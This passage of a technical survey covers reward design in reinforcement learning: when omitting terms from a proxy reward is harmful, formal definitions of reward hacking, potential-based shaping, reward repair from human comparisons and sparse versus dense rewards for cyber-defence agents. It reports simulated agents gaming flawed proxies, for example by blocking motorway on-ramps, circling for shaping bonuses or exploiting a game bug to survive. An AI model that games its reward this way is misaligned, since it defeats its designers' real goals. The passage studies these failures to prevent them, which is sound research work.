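Whether leaving attributes out of a reward is harmful depends on two conditions. First, any sufficiently extreme change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, given some technical assumptions. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. In practice, the damage is often limited because the omitted attributes cannot fall that far. In a house with a single vase, for example, leaving vases out of the reward can lower true utility by at most 5.

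Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation service whose true utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes cannot sum to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the attributes start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a utility of 18. As the algorithm shifts resources to the first two, utility can rise to 20, when all four equal 5. But the proxy is highest when the first two are about 7.1 and the others are 0, which reduces utility to about 14.1, below where it started.

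They propose three remedies:

- *Hold the omitted attributes fixed.* Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. However, the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and possibly unknown set of attributes.
- *Update the proxy regularly.* The person rewards the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use. In the example, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't interfere with the updates. If the robot may waste resources, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.
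- *Do both.* If the person repeatedly rewards the most and least valuable attributes at the current margin while the robot holds the rest fixed, the process converges to the best possible state.

The last two remedies make the reward safe by changing it over time, so a short reward may be enough if someone keeps revising it.

### Is unhackability too strict?

Unhackability forbids a single misranked pair, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to find it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". The definition also treats missed opportunities the same as harm. Suppose the designer of the dust robot sets the penalty at 10 per vase, and some policy collects 16 dust while breaking one vase. Its true reward is 11, but its proxy reward is 6, which is less than A's 8. The proxy is therefore hackable, although it would leave the robot at A with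 every vase intact.

Skalse and colleagues defend the strict version as a starting point because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will pass through. They suggest that later work could ignore small differences in true value or account for how likely the agent is to encounter each policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reasonable proxies and reward hacking relative to a *reference policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true objective is short commuting times. The two correlate under normal driving, but the optimised cars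 block the motorway's on-ramps, which speeds up traffic on the motorway and leaves other drivers waiting indefinitely.

By this definition, whether the dust robot hacks its reward depends on the reference policy. Moving to B is a hack if the reference is A, but not if it is C, because B is no worse than C. This holds even though the robot missed the better policy A.

A high correlation can also be misleading. If a reference policy picks up a unit of dust on half of its steps and independently breaks a vase on one step in 100, the correlation between dust and true reward is about 0.71. If it breaks a vase on only one step in 1,000, the correlation is 0.95. The proxy looks better under the more careful policy only because that policy provides less evidence about vases.

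### Staying close to the reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that an agent can avoid hacking by staying close enough to the reference policy. Let ρ be the correlation, and measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)).

Here χ² measures how differently the new policy and the reference policy visit states and actions. With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and χ² = 4, the true gain is at least 0.375. If the same proxy gain requires χ² = 9, the bound is −0.375, which no longer rules out harm. The theorem applies only if the reference policy has some chance of doing everything the new policy does, so it gives no guarantee about new behaviour.

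The researchers tested a penalty based on χ² in several simulations. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher (less negative) is better:

| Simulation | Reference policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

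The penalty prevented hacking in all three simulations. In the traffic and glucose simulations, it achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, where the proxy leaves out the political damage from some decisions, it achieved only 11 percent. Staying close to known behaviour thus prevented exploitation of the omission but did little to make up for it. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the penalty's strength using the true reward, which a designer usually cannot do.

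Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, went further and trained agents against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. Their bound is slightly tighter, guaranteeing a gain of about 0.41 instead of 0.375 in the example above. In the traffic simulation, their method had a worst-case score of −268, compared with about −19,600 for Laidlaw and colleagues' method, but it scored lower on the actual true reward, 12.7 instead of 16.9.

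The reference policy scores zero on this scale, so a worst-case score of −268 means the agent could still do serious harm. The agent could have guaranteed a zero by copying the reference policy, but its worst-case score was negative in all five environments, so in practice the training did not provide the protection that the theory offers.

The method also requires the designer to guess the correlation. Liu and colleagues tried a range of values in the traffic simulation. Of those from 0.1 to 0.8, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy with more true reward than the reference policy. The others led to reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

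A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and guards against the worst weights. In the traffic simulation, its worst-case score was 0.20 when the researchers considered only the proxy's features, but −0.12 when they used the true reward's features, which include commuting time. This suggests that the method works better against wrong weights than against missing terms.

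### Growing abilities and added terms

In all of these results, whether an omission is safe depends on what the agent can do. Counting only dust is safe until the robot discovers B. A penalty of 2 per vase is safe with A, B and C, but fails if the robot learns to collect 11 dust while breaking one vase. That policy has a proxy reward of 9, more than A's 8, but its true reward is only 6. A simple reward can therefore pass every test on a weak agent and become unsafe as the agent improves. Researchers have also examined this possibility in simulators.

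Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that the gap between what matters and what is evaluated widens as AI systems gain tools. They assume that each tool adds one aspect of quality, and that a fixed share of the pairs of tools each add another. If every pair counts, 4 tools give 10 aspects and 40 tools give 820. An evaluation with two checks per tool would cover 8 of the 10 but only 80 of the 820. Spending on evaluation would have to grow with the square of the number of tools to keep the covered share from falling.

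That conclusion follows from their assumptions, though a single test of the finished work might cover many aspects at once. Their further claim, that hacking must become increasingly severe, is less convincing. In their model, an agent neglects what the evaluation omits because the evaluation rewards something else. If the evaluation covered nothing, the agent would divide its effort exactly as the designer wished, so less coverage doesn't always mean more distortion.

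Adding terms to a reward does not guarantee that it is safe. The theorem about stochastic policies applies however many terms the proxy has. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result holds for any incomplete proxy, so a proxy that covers 99 of 100 attributes can still lead to arbitrarily low utility if the last attribute can fall far enough.

Adding a term to a reward can also create a new problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach its goal. The proxy equals the true reward except at the intermediate state, where it adds a reward one-twentieth as large as the goal's. After reaching the goal, the agent has to wait a long time before it can try again. If the goal is worth 100 and each attempt takes 1,000 steps, pursuing it earns an average of about 0.1 per step, while staying at the intermediate state earns 5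 per step, so the agent never goes on to the goal.

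## What can be proved about adding dense feedback

A bonus for reaching an intermediate state may speed up learning or trap the agent halfway, as in the last example. Researchers have proved which bonuses can never trap the agent and, in simple environments, how much faster an agent can learn with good guidance.

### Why rare rewards are hard to learn from

Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after 20 correct presses in a row, while any mistake resets it. An agent that presses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Every other attempt earns zero, so the agent keeps pressing at random. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a second difficulty, which is that when a long sequence of actions does earn a reward, the agent still has to work out which actions were responsible. If each correct press earned its own reward, the agent would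 make at most one mistake per position and open the lock after at most 20 failures.

An agent rewarded only at the end also needs at most 20 failures if it can see how far the lock has advanced and seeks out positions it has not yet reached. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) note in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that much of the theory of efficient learning relies on such exploration. But in the worst case, an exploring agent must visit every state at least once, which is impractical in a large environment. They observe that practitioners often prefer to shape the reward.

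### A bonus for going in circles

An agent in a corridor is three steps from a goal worth 2, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. To guide the agent, the designer adds +1 for every step nearer to the goal and nothing for steps away. Going straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × (1 + 2) = 4.33. Stepping nearer and back again forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26, so the agent earns more by never reaching the goal.

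The designer could make the goal worth more, but how much more depends on the discount rate γ. An agent next to the goal will prefer finishing to stepping back and forth only if the goal is worth more than 3.74 when γ is 0.9, or more than 48.7 when γ is 0.99.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem when they trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). They explained that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point because they had rewarded it for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away (quoted in Klassen, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, 2016).

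A natural repair is to replace the bonus with a penalty, giving 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. The agent then can't gain reward by circling, but Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* classifies both versions as misaligned if the true objective is to arrive quickly. The penalty version counts wrong steps instead of time, and it fails if the goal moves or the designer was mistaken about which steps lead there.

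### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential-based shaping, which avoids these problems. If Φ(s) is the score, or *potential*, of state s, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When the agent adds up its discounted bonuses, each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

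(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

When the discounted bonuses are added up, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Suppose the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal. The three steps to the goal then earn bonuses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, with a discounted total of 3.0. An agent that goes back and forth forever earns 1.2 for each step nearer and −0.7 for each step back, and its discounted total is also 3.0.

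| Behaviour | Simple bonus: bonuses | Simple bonus: total | Potential-based: bonuses | Potential-based: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 2.71 | 4.33 | 3.0 | 4.62 |
| Back and forth forever | 5.26 | 5.26 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In any environment, the bonuses change every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so a policy is optimal with the bonuses exactly when it is optimal without them. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal. Potential-based shaping is therefore compatible with the strict theorem of Skalse and colleagues.

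Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that adding a bonus without this form changes the best policy for some environment and some base reward. Suppose there is no discounting and two routes between the same two states collect different bonuses. In an environment that offers only these routes, the bonus can outweigh a base reward that slightly favours the other route. To prevent this, the total bonus between two states must depend only on the states themselves, just as the energy needed to lift a weight depends only on the difference in height. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) made this analogy precise by describing potential-based shaping as a kind of gradient.

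The converse matters most to a designer who doesn't know how the environment responds to actions. With that knowledge, other bonuses can be safe too. In the corridor, going straight to the goal is still the best policy if a simple bonus for each step nearer is less than about 0.53. But the designer would have to calculate this limit for each environment and discount rate, whereas the potential-based form is safe without it.

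### The end of an episode

Many tasks end after a finite number of steps, and then the cancellation leaves an extra term. If an episode ends in state s_N after N steps, the bonuses sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent ends up.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how a nonzero potential in a final state can change the best policy. In one example, an agent must choose between two final states, A with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and B with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. At γ = 0.9, starting from a state with zero potential, entering A yields 0 + 900 and entering B yields 100 + 9, so the agent chooses A although B has the higher original reward. Counting the potential as zero in whichever state ends the episode prevents this. The rule also applies to a state where a time limit ends the episode, though that state can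 keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

The correct bonuses may look wrong. Suppose the designer of the corridor uses 3 minus the distance to the goal as the potential. The first two steps earn bonuses of 0.9 and 0.8. Because the goal ends the episode, its potential counts as zero, and the last step has a bonus of −2, which cancels the reward for reaching the goal. But after discounting, this penalty only offsets the earlier bonuses: 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0. A designer who removed it because it seemed to punish success would bring back the problem that Grześ describes.

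### Why a safe bonus may not help

Potential-based shaping cannot fix a misaligned base reward, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged even where that ranking is wrong. If OpenAI had added it to the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon would still have earned more reward than finishing the race, by the same margin.

Potential-based shaping also doesn't guarantee faster learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) considers algorithms that keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. For these algorithms, adding potential-based bonuses has the same effect as adding the potentials to the initial Q-values and training on the original reward. Given the same experience, both learners make the same updates, and with nearly all the usual methods of choosing actions, both have the same probability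 of taking any given action next.

The potential is therefore only a first guess at the value of each state, and a bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the initial estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. In deterministic environments, optimistic estimates reduce the time to polynomial.

In the corridor, a low guess can stop an agent from exploring. If the potential is minus the distance, the guess for the starting state is −3, while its true value is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. If the agent is also allowed to stand still, doing so at the start earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3. An agent that tries this first, and afterwards always takes the action with the highest estimate, never moves. If the potential is 3 minus the distance, standing still at the start earns nothing. The two potentials differ by a constant and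 rank all policies identically, but only the first can trap the agent this way. Practical algorithms occasionally try random actions, so they would eventually escape.

When several agents learn together, potential-based shaping preserves the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Grześ discusses a game with equilibria worth 10 and 9. Both remain equilibria after shaping, but the theorem doesn't determine which one the agents will learn.

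Shaping may speed up learning only slightly in large environments. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains on a humanoid robot, although potential-based shaping terms were less sensitive to changes of scale than ordinary ones.

### How much faster learning can be

The best potential for a state is its true value, the return that the best policy would earn from there. In the corridor, the true values at distances of three, two and one are 1.62, 1.8 and 2. With these as potentials, every step towards the goal has a total reward of 0, and a step back from distance two has a reward of 0.9 × 1.62 − 1.8 = −0.34. The agent can then choose correctly by looking only at the next reward. However, a designer who knew all the true values would already have solved the task.

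In practice, a designer might have a rough estimate of each state's value. For example, Ng and colleagues used a grid in which each step gives a reward of -1 and a move succeeds 80 percent of the time. They estimated the value of a state as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8.

Gupta and colleagues examined how much a designer's rough estimate of each state's value can help. They assume that the true value is at most β times the estimate, where β is at least 1 and a smaller β means a better estimate. Their algorithm keeps its own optimistic estimates, which fall as it gains experience. It scales its bonus for exploring a state by the designer's estimate and caps its own estimate at β times the designer's.

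This cap allows the agent to ignore parts of the environment. Suppose the best policy earns 10 from the current state, and some action earns no immediate reward and leads to a state the designer values at 4. If β is 1.5, that action can be worth at most 6, so the agent soon stops taking it. It also stops visiting states it can reach only through such actions. If β is 3, the action might be worth as much as 12, so the agent has to keep exploring.

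Gupta and colleagues proved a bound on *regret*, the total reward that the agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. The main term of the bound is proportional to

H × β × Ṽ × √(S × A × T),

where H is the length of an attempt, Ṽ the designer's highest estimate, S the number of states the agent cannot rule out, A the number of actions and T the number of attempts. The average loss per attempt then shrinks with √(S/T). If good estimates rule out half of a maze, the agent needs about half as many attempts to reach a given average loss. A standard bound has H² in place of H × β × Ṽ, so there is a further gain if the estimates are well below H.

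In simulated mazes, the algorithm learned faster with the designer's estimates than without them, even when the estimates were true values distorted by random factors. The cap usually helped more than the scaling. The gain was largest in a corridor that extended in both directions from the start, where the agent could rule out one side. It was smaller in a corridor that extended in only one direction, and poor estimates along the only route to a goal slowed learning considerably.

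These results do not directly support the usual practice of adding bonuses to a reward, because the algorithm uses the designer's estimates to decide where to explore and still tries to maximise the original reward. The estimates therefore cannot give the agent a new objective to exploit. But if they break the assumption by valuing a good state too low, the agent may rule out the best route. The proof also covers only environments with finitely many states.

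### Informative rewards in a few places

Potentials based on true values assign a different number to almost every state, which makes the reward hard for a person to check. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* compares six kinds of reward by whether they preserve the best policy, whether people can interpret them and how informative they are for the learner. None has all three properties. A reward for success alone preserves the best policy and is easy to interpret, but it is uninformative. Hand-picked subgoals are interpretable and informative but can change the best policy. Potential-based rewards preserve the best policy and are informative, but they are hard to interpret.

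Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021), in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to combine the three. In their method, a teacher who already knows the best policy designs the reward. The teacher may attach rewards to only a few states besides the goal, and makes these as informative as possible. Any policy that is best under the new reward must also be best under the original. This guarantee is weaker than the one for potential-based shaping, since the new reward may rank inferior policies differently.

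One measure of a reward's informativeness is how much each wrong action loses compared with the best one when only the next few rewards count. The sooner the loss shows, the more informative the reward. In the corridor, when the agent is three steps from the goal, stepping away lowers its long-run return by 0.31. Under the original reward, no difference appears until the third step, but using the true values as potentials makes the full 0.31 appear immediately.

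The algorithm picks the states one at a time. Under technical assumptions, it achieves at least a fraction 1 − e⁻ᶜ of the best possible improvement in a slightly modified measure of informativeness, where c depends on the problem. This minimum is about 63 percent if c is 1 but only about 10 percent if c is 0.1, so the guarantee can be weak.

The researchers tested the method in a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms, with a goal worth 10 and γ = 0.95. First they picked five cells by hand and gave +1 there for the right action and −1 for the others. The agent learned an inferior policy, possibly because it could collect a +1, step back and repeat, for a return of up to 1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3, more than the goal is worth. When the method set the rewards for the same five cells, the agent learned well. It did about as well with three cells that the method chose without expert advice.

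In a second task, the agent had to pick up a key at one end of a line and carry it to the other. It failed to learn from the original reward but succeeded with rewards in five places, including a large one for picking up the key.

These experiments are small, but they show that a reward can be informative without giving feedback everywhere. Density and simplicity therefore conflict less than they first appear to, at least if simplicity means few rewarded states. However, the designer needs to know the solution, or a good approximation to it. The researchers mainly have in mind cases where a teacher has this knowledge, such as educational games and training simulators.

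Later work adapts the reward to the learner. In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the teacher observes the agent's current policy in each round and designs the reward that will help the agent most at that stage. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also describes a method without a teacher, in which the agent designs its own extra rewards. Earlier such methods learned from the rewards the agent had already found, so they struggled when rewards were extremely rare. The new method adds exploration bonuses.

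### Rewards for agents with limited abilities

If the best reward depends on the learner, it may differ from the true objective. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg developed this position in a series of papers that began with *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They define the optimal reward as the one that leads a particular agent to perform best on the true objective. An agent with unlimited computation and perfect knowledge can do no better than to pursue the true objective, but a limited agent may do better with a different reward.

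One of their examples is the *hungry-thirsty domain*, a grid with food in one place and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the true objective counts only the time it spends not hungry. The best training rewards they found also favoured not being thirsty, although thirst is not part of the true objective.

This seems to contradict the advice to put alignment first. To see whether it does, suppose the dust robot can cross a room full of vases or go round it. The true reward is again the dust collected minus 5 per broken vase:

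| Route | True reward | With a charge of 3 for entering the room |
|---|---|---|
| Careful crossing | 10 | 7 |
| Going round | 8 | 8 |
| Clumsy crossing | 5 | 2 |

The robot is clumsy and plans only a few moves ahead. Its planning accounts for the 10 units of dust in the room but not the vase it will break, so under the true reward it enters the room and earns 5. If entering carries an immediate penalty of 3, its predicted reward for crossing the room falls to 7, so it goes around instead and earns a true reward of 8.

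The penalty makes the reward misaligned if the comparison includes careful crossing, which now ranks below going round. But this robot cannot cross carefully, and both rewards rank its two available routes correctly. Both are therefore aligned under the definition that covers only behaviours the agent can carry out, and the better reward is the one that compensates for the robot's short-sightedness. The example doesn't refute the advice to put alignment first, but it shows that an aligned reward need not copy the true objective.

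If the robot later learns to cross carefully, the penalty will keep it on the worse route, where it earns 2 units less true reward. Potential-based shaping avoids this by subtracting 3 when the robot enters and adding 3 back when it leaves (ignoring discounting). A robot that plans only a short way ahead still goes round because it accounts only for the subtraction, while one that plans further also accounts for the 3 it gets back and crosses.

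The refund wouldn't help a robot that plans far ahead but wrongly believes it is careful. That robot needs a lasting charge, which the designer must remove once the robot's skill improves. Knox recommends that designers first write an aligned reward without shaping, then add any shaping as a separate function. They can then train the robot with the charge, measure its performance by the aligned reward alone, and notice when the charge starts to do harm.

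## Experiments in simulators and on robots

Knox's advice to train on one reward and measure performance by another requires that somebody can measure the true objective. This is straightforward in a simulator, where researchers can write down a true reward, withhold it from the agent and calculate it afterwards. They have used this method to find out how much true reward an agent loses when it trains on a flawed proxy, and whether agents do better with sparse or dense rewards.

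### Training on a flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out the first systematic study of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: motorway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies give the right considerations the wrong weights. Others use a different measure for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time, or apply the right measure to only part of the system. The researchers then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

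| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | True reward falls in larger models | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health cost too small | Weight | No | No |
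| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting replaces the score | Measure | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Measure | Yes | No |

Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, and a wrong or missing measure did harm in three of four. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but Liu and colleagues' method also handled wrong weights better than missing terms. A designer who simplifies a reward should probably worry more about which terms to drop than about the exact weights of the rest.

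The table covers only the effect of larger models. When the researchers trained a Riverraid agent for longer on the proxy that undervalues smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell. With the other Riverraid proxy, more skilled agents survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the true reward rose too. But some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, where it can survive indefinitely without firing.

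In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain model size. With average speed as the proxy, the larger models blocked the on-ramp, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, while smaller ones let the car merge. A designer who tested only small models would not have seen the problem. Monitoring the proxy reward would not always have revealed it either. When the researchers gave the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell.

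Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted, smaller model. They tested three detectors on five tasks. Each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50.

### Repairing a reward

If a proxy overrates only a few behaviours, correcting those may be easier than designing a better reward from the start. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested this idea on the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations and on a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the hand-written reward and adds a learned correction:

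1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Ask a person to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of human drivers.
3. If the hand-written reward ranked the two correctly, change it as little as possible. If it ranked them wrongly, lower the reward for the worse behaviour.
4. Train a new agent on the corrected reward and repeat.

Suppose the dust-only reward has led the cleaning robot to policy B (10 dust, one broken vase), and the reference policy is A (8 dust, none broken). The person prefers A. The method corrects the ranking by subtracting more than 2 from the reward for B. Adding more than 2 to the reward for A would also correct the ranking, but it would encourage the robot to copy the reference policy instead of looking for a better one.

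The researchers simulated the person by generating somewhat noisy comparisons from the true reward. Each round used 361 comparisons in the grid and the traffic simulation, 1,521 in the insulin simulation and 6,241 in the pandemic simulation. After two rounds, agents trained on the repaired reward did much better than agents whose reward was learned from scratch, except in traffic, where both did equally well. Over nine runs, repair significantly outperformed every alternative at some stage in the other three simulations. No alternative significantly outperformed repair in any simulation once the comparisons had begun.

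In the grid, the method that learned from scratch rewarded the agent for entering any cell with a tomato, even after 1,800 comparisons. So the agent stayed in one such cell instead of watering all the tomatoes, much like an agent that goes in circles to collect a shaping bonus.

The insulin simulation also shows that two rewards can both be sensible without either being a safe substitute for the other. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and cost as the true objective. Their larger models gave so much insulin that treatment became more expensive overall, even though avoiding one emergency visit, at $1,350, would pay for about 4,200 units of insulin at $0.32 each. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues swapped the two rewards, and their agent saved money but worsened the patient's health. This fits Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability, under which if one reward is hackable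 with respect to another, the reverse is also true.

These results give some support to starting with a short reward and repairing it. For example, when the researchers removed the speed term from the traffic reward, one round of comparisons was enough to repair it. But the first reward must contain some information about the task. When they used a randomly initialised neural network as the first reward in the grid, repair did not achieve near-optimal performance, and they suggest that learning from scratch would probably be better in such cases.

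The repaired reward is also no longer simple, because the correction is a neural network with several hidden layers. The designer has less to write, but nobody can check the result by reading it. A repair may not last, since performance in the insulin simulation eventually deteriorated when the researchers trained new agents on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair. Given the sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues found, it seems wise to repeat the comparisons whenever the agent becomes more capable.

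It's also unclear how well the method would work with real people. Two rounds in the pandemic simulation require 12,482 judgements about complete courses of policy, and the researchers used simulated judgements partly because expert ones would have been too expensive.

### Sparse and dense rewards in cyber defence

A reward can also fail without being exploited, if the agent learns too little from it. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) used two simulators to compare sparse and dense rewards for agents that defend a computer network. In Yawning Titan, an attacker enters a chain of 2 to 50 computers and spreads from one to the next. It attacks in 90 percent of steps and always succeeds. The defender can scan the network, restore a computer or, in an extended version, place a decoy. MiniCAGE is more realistic, with 13 computers in three subnetworks and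 145 possible actions. Its attacker takes the shortest route to an operational server.

The researchers tested five rewards:

| Reward at each step | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if the attacker holds no computer | +1 if the attacker holds no computer and is still in the user subnetwork |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker holds every computer | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
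| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each computer the attacker holds | Not tested |
| Complex dense negative | The same, with charges for the defender's actions | The simulator's standard reward |

They trained 25 agents on each reward in each configuration and evaluated every agent over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. To compare the agents, they used a score that did not depend on the training reward. It is the larger of two counts: the computers that the attacker holds during a step and those it holds at the end. The usual rewards depend only on the end of a step, so they miss a computer that the attacker captures and the defender restores within the same step.

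The table gives the average score and the average over the worst 5 percent of cases for agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. Lower scores are better. The Yawning Titan figures are for the version with decoys.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, average | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
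| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the two rewards with a sparse positive part were clearly the best. With 50 computers and the attacker moving first, they led to the optimal policy in all 25 runs, while neither dense reward ever did. The scores were 0.90 for the sparse positive reward and 12.53 for the dense negative one.

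Training also fluctuated 20 to 30 times as much with the dense rewards. However, the researchers define this measure using the training reward and mention no adjustment for its scale. A dense reward can range from 0 to −50 in a single step, so some of the difference may be due to scale. On a rescaled measure of how much final results vary between runs, the dense negative reward tied with the sparse positive one.

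In MiniCAGE, agents trained on sparse rewards did only slightly better on average than those trained on the standard dense reward, and they did worse in the worst 5 percent of cases. The standard reward heavily penalizes disruption of the operational server, and agents trained on it allowed only 0.03 disruptions per episode, compared with 0.28 for the sparse positive reward. But they defended much of the rest of the network poorly. The attacker gained privileged access to computers in the middle subnetwork 21.8 times per episode, compared with 1.3 times under the sparse positive reward.

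The standard reward penalizes restoring one computer as much as leaving a user's computer under the attacker's control for ten steps. Agents trained on it restored user computers 16 times per episode, compared with 63 times for agents trained on the sparse positive reward. Overall, the sparse-reward agents used the restore action less, although their reward did not penalize it, because they stopped the attacker early and had less to repair elsewhere.

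Which agent is better depends on how much worse a disrupted server is than a few captured computers. Bates and colleagues consider it untenable to sacrifice the middle of a network to protect one server. Their score is independent of the training reward, but it still reflects a view about what matters, because it counts all computers equally and so favours the sparse agents.

### Why the sparse positive reward won

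Each episode begins with the attacker controlling no computers, so an untrained defender starts in the rewarded state and can learn to stay there. In Yawning Titan with the attacker moving first, agents trained on the sparse positive reward received it on all 100 steps of an average episode. The reward is sparse only in that it distinguishes few states, since it arrives as often as any dense reward.

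The sparse negative reward has the opposite problem. It penalises only total defeat, so the signal disappears as the defender improves. In Yawning Titan with decoys and the attacker moving first, agents trained on this reward had an average return of 0.0, the highest possible, while the attacker held 9.3 computers on average. In MiniCAGE the reward penalised only disruption of the server, yet these agents allowed 4.93 disruptions per episode, more than any others. They had failed to learn to prevent disruptions, rather than exploiting the reward.

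Both winning rewards include a positive number, so the researchers checked whether sign or sparsity explained the result. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, giving 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. They also made the dense negative reward positive by giving +1 for each computer the attacker did not hold. In episodes of fixed length, neither change affects the ranking of policies.

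With ten computers, no decoys and the attacker moving first, the shifted sparse reward still produced the optimal policy in all 25 runs. The dense positive reward scored 1.49, close to the dense negative reward's 1.57 and well above the optimum of 0.90, so the reward's sign was not the main cause.

But the learning algorithm may have contributed. The researchers also found that adding a constant to the sparse reward could badly disrupt PPO. The standard implementation limits the combined size of updates to the policy and to the network that predicts future reward, so large prediction errors leave only small updates for the policy. After the researchers separated the two and adjusted some settings, the constant mattered much less.

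They made this correction only for sparse rewards. The dense negative reward can reach −50 per step in the largest network, so the same problem could have hindered agents trained on dense rewards even more. This matters because the dense negative reward is almost identical to the evaluation score, so if agents trained on it score badly, the likely cause is a failure of learning and not a misaligned reward. Sparse rewards also did better on average with a second algorithm, DQN, so the fault is not confined to PPO. However, when DQN was used and the defender moved first, the dense negative reward did best, at 0.77 against 1.25 and 2.12 for the two successful sparse rewards.

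### When the sparse reward becomes too rare

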